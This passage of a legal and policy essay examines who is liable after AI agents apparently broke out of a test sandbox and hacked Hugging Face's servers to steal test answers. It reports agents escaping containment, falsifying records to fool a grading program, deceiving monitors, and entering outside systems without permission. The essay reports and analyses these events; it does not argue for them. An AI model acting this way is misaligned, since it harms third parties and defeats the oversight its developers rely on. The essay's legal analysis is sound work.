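Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar but more hesitant conclusion in July. Nobody had died and the financial damage was limited, so only the clause on deception could apply. They doubted that deception would be easy to prove, since one could argue that the agents had simply used every available means to solve their tasks. They thought the hardest condition to meet was the requirement of increased catastrophic risk, because stealing test answers is far from a mass-casualty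 attack. New York and Illinois define reportable incidents identically, so the same doubts apply there.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported a different reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, because the law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking.

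Arnold and Llerena wrote, and Snow spoke, before the detailed reports of 26 August. The falsified records disclosed in those reports strengthen the argument that the agents used deceptive techniques. But the records were mostly meant to fool the marking program, and it is unclear whether that program counts as the developer's "controls or monitoring".

The legislators made the duty to report depend on the model's behaviour and the size of the harm, and left out the company's own failures. Suppose two companies run the same dangerous test without switching on their monitors. One company's model hides what it did, and the other's openly attacks a stranger's servers. If nobody is hurt, only the first company might have to report, although both were equally careless and the second missed an attack that its model did not hide. The critics' complaint is strongest on this point, though it has little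 to do with the word "autonomy".

Companies also have to report very little. A Californian report must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. OpenAI could meet these requirements with a report in which the agents are the subject of every sentence. Arnold and Llerena want officials to be able to ask whether the company had seen similar incidents before, whether it had secured the test properly and how long it took to notice the breach. They also suggest that a safety or security failure should itself be a reason to report.

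The EU Code is better on this point. A company that signed it must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, whether or not the model deceived anyone. It must also analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that contributed to them and any "failures or circumventions" of safeguards. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to report.

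But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could therefore argue that the rules did not apply to the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The Code's signatories do accept that they should also manage risks during development, including before a model goes on the market. If the exception does cover tests of unreleased models, the gap exists because the drafters wrote the Act mainly for products, not because of how anyone describes the AI.

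### Did the wording or the politics weaken New York's law?

New York offers a useful comparison, because its legislators kept the language about autonomy while cutting the duties. In the first version, the model acts "with no meaningful human intervention". In the final version, it acts with no meaningful human "oversight, intervention, or supervision". The rest changed a good deal:

- The first version prohibited a developer from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required appropriate safeguards against such a risk. The final version requires developers to publish and follow their own safety framework.
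- The first version's reportable incidents included "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if these showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final version uses California's list.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

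The original bill's list of incidents would have been more likely to cover the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI's controls had plainly failed. The bill's ban on risky deployment would not have helped, because its definition of "deploy" excluded training and evaluating a model. The final law is stronger in one way because it requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally and send summaries to the state.

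MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text, and the sponsor negotiated a compromise. These cuts didn't require anyone to believe in rogue machines. If autonomy wording weakened duties by itself, the first version, which also used it, should have been weak too.

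One clause in both versions sounds like the excuse critics fear. Under it, the law does not prevent a developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm, and a "factor" could perhaps include the behaviour of the developer's own model. But the clause only lets a company make the argument, and the legislators also stated that the law relieves nobody of duties under other laws. California's AB 316, by contrast, bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

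OpenAI has since asked California to toughen SB 53, which it once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request came shortly after OpenAI disclosed an event that the law did not require it to report.

### Making the robot pay

Legislators have considered giving machines a legal duty. In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots in the long run, which would make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less anyone can regard it as a simple tool of its manufacturer, owner or user, and that ordinary liability rules might then leave victims without compensation.

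Supporters compared the idea to company law, arguing that a robot with an insurance policy or fund in its own name could owe money as a company does. A victim could then claim against the fund without working out which programmer had made the mistake.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics from 14 European countries published an open letter against the proposal. They argued that it overestimated what robots could do and owed too much to science fiction. They also rejected the comparison with companies, because people represent and direct a company, and nobody would do this for a robot. Nathalie Nevejans, a law professor who signed the letter, told Politico that legal personhood would erase manufacturers' responsibility.

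Making the robot a legal person would add little if the manufacturer still had to pay whatever the robot could not, as the letter's opponents could propose. Legislators can require manufacturers to buy insurance without calling the robot a person. If the manufacturer did not have to pay the rest, it could make a risky product a poorly funded "person" and leave victims with whatever the fund contained.

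In the same resolution, the Parliament stated that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. It added that the more a robot can learn, and the longer its training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. The Parliament thus drew opposite conclusions from autonomy, that the robot might have to pay and that its trainer should bear more responsibility.

The idea of making autonomous technology a legal person failed. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission concluded that people or existing organisations could generally be held to account for harm from even fully autonomous technology, and that new laws aimed at them would be better than a new kind of legal person. In October 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience".

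Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah prohibited its government bodies from recognising AI as a person in 2024. The lists suggest that legislators were at least as worried about rights for rivers and animals as about companies using software to avoid liability. These laws stop a company from naming its AI as the legal person who owes compensation, but they don't establish who does.

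Bills introduced in Missouri and Ohio in 2025 tried to fill that gap and to declare AI non-sentient. The Missouri bill would make the owner or user who employed an AI system responsible for the harm it causes, and developers liable for design defects. Making owners and users responsible could benefit a developer whose customers run its agents, since the customer would be the obvious defendant. But under the bill, describing a system as "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself reduce anyone's liability.

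## Can a company avoid liability by saying that the AI acted on its own?

Few legislatures have decided in advance who pays when an AI system causes harm, so courts mostly have to apply laws written for people, products and ordinary companies. In civil lawsuits, the excuse that the AI acted on its own has mostly failed so far. It may work much better in criminal cases, where prosecutors usually have to prove intent.

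### An airline and its chatbot

The best-known test of this excuse began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt flew at full price and then applied. The airline refused because its actual policy didn't allow applications after the trip.

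In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline told a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

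Rivers read an argument that Air Canada barely developed as a claim that its chatbot was a person, and people often retell the case as if the airline had said this itself. His decision binds no other court, and giving a customer wrong information is a much simpler wrong than breaking into a stranger's servers. But to hold the airline liable, Rivers needed to find only that it ran the website and had been careless about it. He did not find out how the chatbot had produced its answer, or whether anyone at the airline could have predicted it.

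### What California forbids companies to argue

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars the defense that an AI acted on its own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the law's main clause. If a defendant "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, "it shall not be a defense" that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This applies to the developer, a firm that adapts the developer's model and the deployer.

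AB 316 removes one defence but does not create a new claim. A plaintiff still has to prove whatever the rest of the law requires, such as carelessness. Defendants can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Because it is part of the Civil Code and concerns harm to a plaintiff, the law does not help prosecutors.

Suppose a delivery company's scheduling agent cancels a hospital's order of medicines. The company can't tell a California jury that the agent decided this by itself. It can still show two years of records in which the agent never cancelled an order, and argue that it had no warning. That seems fair, since a company that tested its agent deserves a better result than one that didn't. But Nguyen and colleagues mainly fear that companies will present harm as something nobody could have foreseen, and AB 316 allows that. A jury may hear little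 difference between "the AI did it by itself" and "nobody could have expected the AI to do it", and judges will have to decide where one ends and the other begins.

### Employees, products and carelessness

An employer usually has to pay for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the conduct. If courts treated AI agents like employees, a company could rarely avoid liability by arguing that its agent had disobeyed. Courts have not done so, because the law of agency recognizes only people and organizations as agents.

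The comparison would also give "rogue" a legal meaning, because an employer can escape liability for an employee who acts for purely private reasons. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an auditor it employed who, because of a grudge against the company, had put the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI would mark the test it had set them, not for a private purpose. That makes them more like a van driver who crashes while speeding to finish his deliveries, and in that case the employer is usually liable.

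A company sued for negligence could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did, but this may not help it much. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may see unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. This prediction fits the experiment in which people blamed a developer about as harshly for skipping tests as for ignoring the results.

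Companies are usually strictly liable for defective products, and a product that does something dangerous without instructions, such as a car that accelerates by itself, may well be defective. The harder question is whether an AI system is a product or a service, because strict liability usually doesn't apply to services. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) raises this question in connection with *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old who killed himself after using a chatbot. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the product claims proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

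Lawyers now plead both strict liability and negligence. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn under each, so the negligence claims could survive if a judge decided that strict liability didn't apply. Neither kind of claim was designed for a case like the Hugging Face break-in, but strict product liability fits it especially badly, because the model behind most of the attack was never on sale and the strict rule traditionally covers injuries and property damage, not the cost of cleaning up after a hack.

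### Why hacking law may reach nobody

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested to the Senate subcommittee that held the "Rogue AI" hearing on 30 September 2026 that it replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the break-in. The journalist Derek Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes him as saying the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

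The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. Even its clauses on careless damage require the access itself to be intentional. Applied to the Hugging Face break-in, it runs into trouble at each step:

1. The agents entered the servers, but the law does not treat them as persons, so nobody can charge them.
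2. OpenAI is a legal person, and prosecutors can charge a company. They usually have to show that an employee committed the crime while working for it and partly for its benefit.
3. No employee told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew they were doing it at the time.
4. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized.

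So the agents committed the act but are not legal persons, and the people at OpenAI did not intend it. Sokhansanj (2026) identifies the same problem in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, writing that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in and that Congress may need to act.

Lawyers disagree about how firm this obstacle is. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, thinks only the first company this happened to could say it didn't know its model would behave that way. He argues that after a second, third or fourth incident, the next one is at least "knowing".

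Kajunju's argument supports a finding of recklessness better than a finding of intent. A brewery knows that some of its customers will drive drunk, but it doesn't intend any particular crash. The argument for intent would be much stronger against a company that repeated the test without fixing the gap in its barriers, because that company could be nearly certain of the result.

Prosecutors have two other ways to establish what a company knew. One is wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and took care not to find out. The other is to combine what different employees knew, as a federal appeals court allowed in a case against the Bank of New England in 1987. Different groups at OpenAI held different warnings, but even taken together, what its staff knew in early July didn't include an attack on Hugging Face. Courts have also been reluctant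 to combine employees' intent in the same way.

LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm proposed two changes to the law. Congress could amend the hacking law so that people could sue developers and deployers for losses when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. It could also make them strictly liable, regardless of intent or care, for serious physical injury or death connected with such an attack. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so a victim of a similar attack would have to rely on the first change.

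Ohm thought existing law could apply to AI companies. Roll Call reports that he recommended state injury law and the FTC's powers over unfair and deceptive practices, and praised the common law for adapting old principles to new situations. His doubts were about crimes and other offences that depend on intent.

### The FTC chairman and the tool

The FTC can act against a company without proving that the company meant harm. Under the FTC's founding statute, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them.

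At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that anthropomorphizing AI agents was an attempt to shield companies from liability for results they had caused, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. When a tool does what someone tells it to do, Ferguson said, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?"

Ferguson offered no evidence in those remarks that companies choose such language for that purpose. His comparison also fits the break-in poorly, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A better comparison for OpenAI would be someone who leaves a powerful machine running unattended, since that person is also responsible for the damage.

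Ferguson's remarks are also hard to reconcile with Ohm's experiment. Ohm's version of the report sounds like a confession because it treats the agents as people who knew what they were doing. If the agents are only tools, a prosecutor has to ask what the people using them intended, and it seems nobody intended a break-in. Calling the agents tools therefore helps a regulator who doesn't need to prove intent, but it could help the company in a hacking case.

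Ferguson had been wary of policing AI companies before. In 2024, as an FTC commissioner, he opposed the agency's settlement with Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that the agency should not penalize a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool, and the FTC cancelled the order after he became chairman. His position on agents doesn't necessarily contradict that argument, because OpenAI built the model, ran the test and failed to contain it, and no outside user was involved in the break-in.

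Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will need permanent records of who authorized a task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced. A regulator could use such records to see which people made the decisions, however the company described its agents.

The FTC has opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the nonprofit whose researchers helped investigate the break-in. The FTC investigation reportedly concerns controls on agents, the handling of consumers' data and incidents in which agents got out of their test environments. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios reported later that month that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the FTC could enforce the voluntary safety commitments that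 AI companies signed at the White House in September.

### The lawsuits over the break-in

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI, but others have. These are the main suits that arose from the break-in and the incidents that came to light after it:

| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Defendants | Legal basis | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | 29 September | OpenAI | Unfair competition, through a breach of California's hacking law | An order against unauthorized access; no damages |
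| Public Citizen and three other groups | November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair competition | Court orders |
| The state of California | 16 November | OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Court orders, penalties, repayment and surrender of profits |

LASST found a way to use California's hacking statute without a prosecutor. The state's Unfair Competition Law lets private parties sue, though not for damages, over business practices that break another law. The hacking statute covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses "or cause[s] to be accessed" a computer. "Knowingly" is easier to prove than "intentionally", and "causes" could cover a company whose AI agents gained the access.

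Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges both that the agents knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST blames OpenAI's decisions to switch off cyber safeguards and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended. It cites AB 316 to block the defense that the agents did the hacking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, quotes LASST's lawyers as writing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

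AB 316 may help LASST less than this suggests, because it would stop OpenAI from blaming the agents but would not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the access. If LASST relies on the agents' knowledge instead, it has to persuade a judge to accept a new legal rule that a company knows what its AI system "knows".

The statute also concerns harm to the plaintiff, and nobody hacked LASST. The group says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar injury in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna, so the argument has some support. But LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and attributed its silence to "structural reasons". Victims may prefer not to sue, which is a weakness of any policy that depends on liability.

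OpenAI called the break-in a serious incident and said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". Constantin cites a CNBC report that the case seemed to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

California does not need to show that it was itself injured. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

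The deception claim depends on whether OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading, not on who decided to attack Hugging Face, so the company can't avoid it by saying that the AI acted on its own. The nuisance claim is less certain. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares, such as a blocked road or a polluted river, and American courts have disagreed about how far it extends to dangerous products. California's courts accepted a nuisance claim against makers of lead paint, while Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer. The claim is attractive to the state because a judge can order a company to remove a danger before it does more harm.

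The penalties might be small. The state wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be at most $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted every misled customer. The orders, and the surrender of any profits from the practices, probably matter more to both sides.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, who said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had made great efforts to "understand and address misaligned model activity", published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

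Here a company is using "misaligned" in its own defence, much as critics would expect. But if every major laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Doing the same as its rivals doesn't prove that a company was careful, either. In a 1932 American case, a court held a tugboat company responsible for losing barges in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but the judge wrote that a whole industry may lag behind what care requires.

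Bonta's lawyers make the models' conduct part of the state's case against OpenAI. They wrote that the company "developed, trained and evaluated dangerous models that fail to follow instructions" and that cheat and deceive their monitors. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), written by lawyers for Public Citizen and its allies, describes agents that "escaped", and agents "acting without human control" that got into an Australian healthcare database and filed a false report with the Philadelphia police. These plaintiffs evidently expect a judge to treat loss of control as a charge against the companies, not as their excuse.

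Other officials are also pursuing OpenAI. Florida sued it in June over the dangers of ChatGPT, claiming negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. A coalition of state attorneys general has demanded answers about the break-in. In the press release *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General said that OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, although the model was for internal use. People trying to hold a company accountable can also misdescribe an event, and in a lawsuit the company's lawyers would use the mistake against them.

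The lawsuits over the break-in are at an early stage. OpenAI has responded to them in the press, but no court seems to have ruled yet on the argument that the agents acted on their own.

### Existing law or a new law

The Trump administration wants to rely on existing law rather than new rules. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better. Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, and warned of unspecified consequences.

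Senator Hawley thinks this is not enough. At the September hearing, he complained that AI executives admit their product is out of control and then immediately say "But we're not responsible for it". That is a caricature, at least of the document they had signed the day before, which included a statement that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. But a voluntary statement of responsibility doesn't oblige anyone to pay. Hawley's bill with Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would put that obligation into federal law. Graham wrote on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse and Roll Call reported only a plan to do so.

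The two sides are closer than they sound, since both want companies to pay for the harm their agents do. Liu reports that Hawley asked why this shouldn't simply be "a standard doctrine of American law". Support for relying on existing law also extends beyond the administration's allies. Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026) reports that Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, has called for enforcing the laws already on the books.

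The administration's case is strongest for consumer protection and ordinary negligence claims, where regulators and plaintiffs can already act. It is weakest for the hacking charges Trump threatened, because the Justice Department would have to prove intent. Agencies can't remove that requirement, so Congress would have to. Hawley's reckless design test would help because it doesn't require that anyone wanted the harm. His proposal for users who deploy an agent "to commit crimes" adds less, because those users already have the intent that hacking law requires.

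### Developer or deployer

Neither approach settles who pays when one company builds an agent and another uses it. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the think tank Center for a New American Security, told Eastland it is still unclear whether developers must secure their models against contributing to any harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give. Developers and users both affect what an agent does, and there are few precedents.

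Suppose an online shop uses a developer's agent to manage its stock. The agent can't log in to a supplier's website, so it breaks in and accidentally wipes the supplier's records. The supplier sues both companies. The shop says that it asked for a stock check and that the developer sold it a model that hacks. The developer says that the shop ignored its advice to require human approval. Under AB 316, neither company can defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but each can still argue that the other was at fault.

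In California the supplier could probably recover its whole financial loss from either company if both were at fault, and leave them to divide it. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the supplier would go without part of its compensation if one of them went bankrupt. The developer's terms of service might shift the cost from the developer to the shop, but they wouldn't bind the supplier, who never agreed to them.

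Hawley's bill distinguishes reckless design from reckless deployment, which seems sensible because a shop can't inspect how a model was trained and a developer often can't see what access the shop has granted. But many accidents come from a combination of two ordinary mistakes. If neither company had been reckless, the new law wouldn't help the supplier, who would still have to prove negligence. OpenAI can't pass the blame on in this way in the Hugging Face case, because it both built the agents and ran them.

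## Does the misalignment framing steer remedies towards technical fixes inside the companies?

Critics suspect that the word "misaligned" influences which remedies people choose to prevent future harm. If the fault lies in the model, the natural remedy is better training and testing, which the company that made the model is best placed to do. A regulator, a licence or a ban might be the remedy if the fault lies instead in a decision to run the model.

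This suspicion is about remedies that are both technical and in-house. A remedy is technical if it changes the model or the computer systems around it, and in-house if the company decides for itself whether it has done enough. The two don't always go together. A government inspector who tests a model applies a technical remedy from outside, and a company that replaces a reckless manager applies an in-house remedy that isn't technical.

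### The case against looking only at the model

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, checked the categories of the 2016 paper on accidents against real failures, including the fatal Uber crash of 2018. The car's human safety operator had been looking at her phone. Crash investigators found that Uber's managers could review operators' behavior on drives but rarely did, and they blamed an "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe add that Uber was in effect testing its cars on the public, so it should have expected them to fail and taken precautions. In July 2026, OpenAI similarly had monitoring programs that it did not run on the hacking test.

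Raji and Dobbe also discuss a case in which the technology did what its owner wanted. Netflix released customers' viewing records so that outsiders could compete to improve its recommendations. Customers sued over their privacy, and Netflix cancelled a follow-up contest. American law protects video records unusually well, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have cancelled it otherwise. They point out that complaints about screen addiction, which have less legal support, had not changed companies' decisions much.

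Raji and Dobbe want the people a system affects to have a say in what counts as safe and a real way to object, which would bring in outsiders. But in their Uber example, the remedy is a better safety culture, which a company can promise and judge by itself. Dobbe returned to the complaint in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), his reply to the *International AI Safety Report*.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different argument for a similar view in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a harmful website. The email may look like any other urgent request, and the model that writes it has no access to the website. Training can't teach the model to refuse to write phishing emails unless it refuses to write emails at all. The defence therefore has to be outside the model,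 for instance in software that scans incoming mail.

They think people still believe that safety is a property of the model because it would be convenient for everyone if it were true. A company could test a model, declare it safe and owe compensation only if that guarantee failed. They also distrust companies' own tests of how criminals could use a model. A company that discovers a dangerous use it can't prevent has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway, so it has an incentive not to look. They therefore want outsiders to lead these tests.

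Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they concede that the argument applies less strongly to accidents and to systems that game their rewards. That makes it weaker for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's customer set-up could have made such attacks much rarer, which supports looking beyond the model. But the model's training had rewarded some cheating, and safeguards outside the model, such as mail scanners, don't correct that. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, takes the more defensible position that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it.

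In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether companies' progress on alignment is distinct from progress in general ability. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score, then measured how closely results on various safety tests correlated with it. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers use to measure alignment, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at about 0.68, so these alignment tests were measuring much the same thing as capability tests.

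A company could therefore raise its alignment results just by training a larger model, then announce the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and say it can happen without any intent to mislead. But training a larger model doesn't improve results on every test. More capable models were somewhat worse at resisting prompts designed to get around their safeguards, and much more likely to have knowledge useful for weapons.

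The study is from 2024, and its alignment tests measured whether people liked a model's answers. When OpenAI called its agents "misaligned" in 2026, it meant instead that they had broken out of a test. Still, the agents had scored reasonably well on alignment tests before the attack, so the worry that companies can satisfy such tests without becoming safer has held up. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote the study, had helped to establish "rogue AIs" as a category of risk, but using that vocabulary evidently didn't make them trust the companies' technical fixes.

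### What the companies promised and what others asked for

OpenAI wrote that its models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Its best-publicized responses were to monitor training more closely, delay Astra and pause some training. These measures restrain a model that may still be misaligned, whereas critics of the word would expect the company to concentrate on correcting the model. The measures were in-house, but they dealt with the company's conduct as much as the model's.

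The AI companies responded jointly on 29 September, when the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. President Trump, Elon Musk and the president of OpenAI also signed it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. The companies also wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

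Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, adds that the controls should monitor models' "capabilities and alignment" and stop them from hacking other systems, and that nobody announced any means of enforcement. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but the reported terms give rivals no such role. The auditor is the only outsider, and the accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor's findings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

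Other people made demands of OpenAI or the government. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that AI executives pressed OpenAI for details within days of the disclosure. OpenAI replied that external advisers were helping with its review and that a technical report would follow. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also met OpenAI's executives and requested $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

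The main remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | Who promised it or asked for it | Kind | Who could insist on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring that raises an alert within 30 minutes | OpenAI | Technical | OpenAI |
| Controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment | Signatories of the White House accord | Technical | Each company, and perhaps the FTC if a company misleads the public about it |
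| An external auditor and a board committee | Signatories of the White House accord | Organizational | Each company, and perhaps the FTC if a company misleads the public about it |
| Investigations of how training produced the behaviour, with a role for outside researchers | METR | Technical | Nobody, unless the companies agree |
| Computing power for cyber defence, and publication of the details | Clement Delangue | Compensation and disclosure | Nobody, unless Hugging Face sues |
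| New legislation | Lina Khan | Legal | Congress, then regulators |
| Liability, regulation and an end to the race | Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center | Legal | Courts and regulators |

The companies offered organizational remedies as well as technical ones, and METR, an outsider, asked for a technical one. The companies' promises differ from the critics' demands mostly in whether anyone can enforce them. No one can force a company to keep the promises it made at the White House, except where breaking them would deceive the public, whereas a regulator or judge could enforce what Khan and Pascal want.

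Khan, the former FTC chair, dismissed the accord, saying that "self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). She recalled that social media companies had also said, a decade earlier, that old rules didn't fit their technology and that they would police themselves. She wants Congress to legislate, as it did for railroads, medicines and nuclear power. She also has little faith in the FTC's current investigation, because its chairman has said that Trump decides what the agency does.

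The comparison with social media is imperfect, because a platform can profit from a user's compulsion, while OpenAI gained nothing obvious from attacking a partner. An AI company therefore has more reason of its own to prevent a break-in, but that reason was not enough in July. Duball also cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack and that executives had asked for faster testing. If that is right, better monitors would have addressed only part of the problem, and an auditor with access to those emails might have found the rest.

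Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard of self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions open. Trump defended it by saying that the models are so complex that they are very hard for outsiders to examine. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is evidence against this, though it went only as far as OpenAI allowed.

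### Bans and treaties

The people who fear misalignment most have asked for restrictions that go far beyond the accord. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, published a one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would end only when there was broad scientific consensus that such AI could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both pioneers of the field, signed it, as did the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

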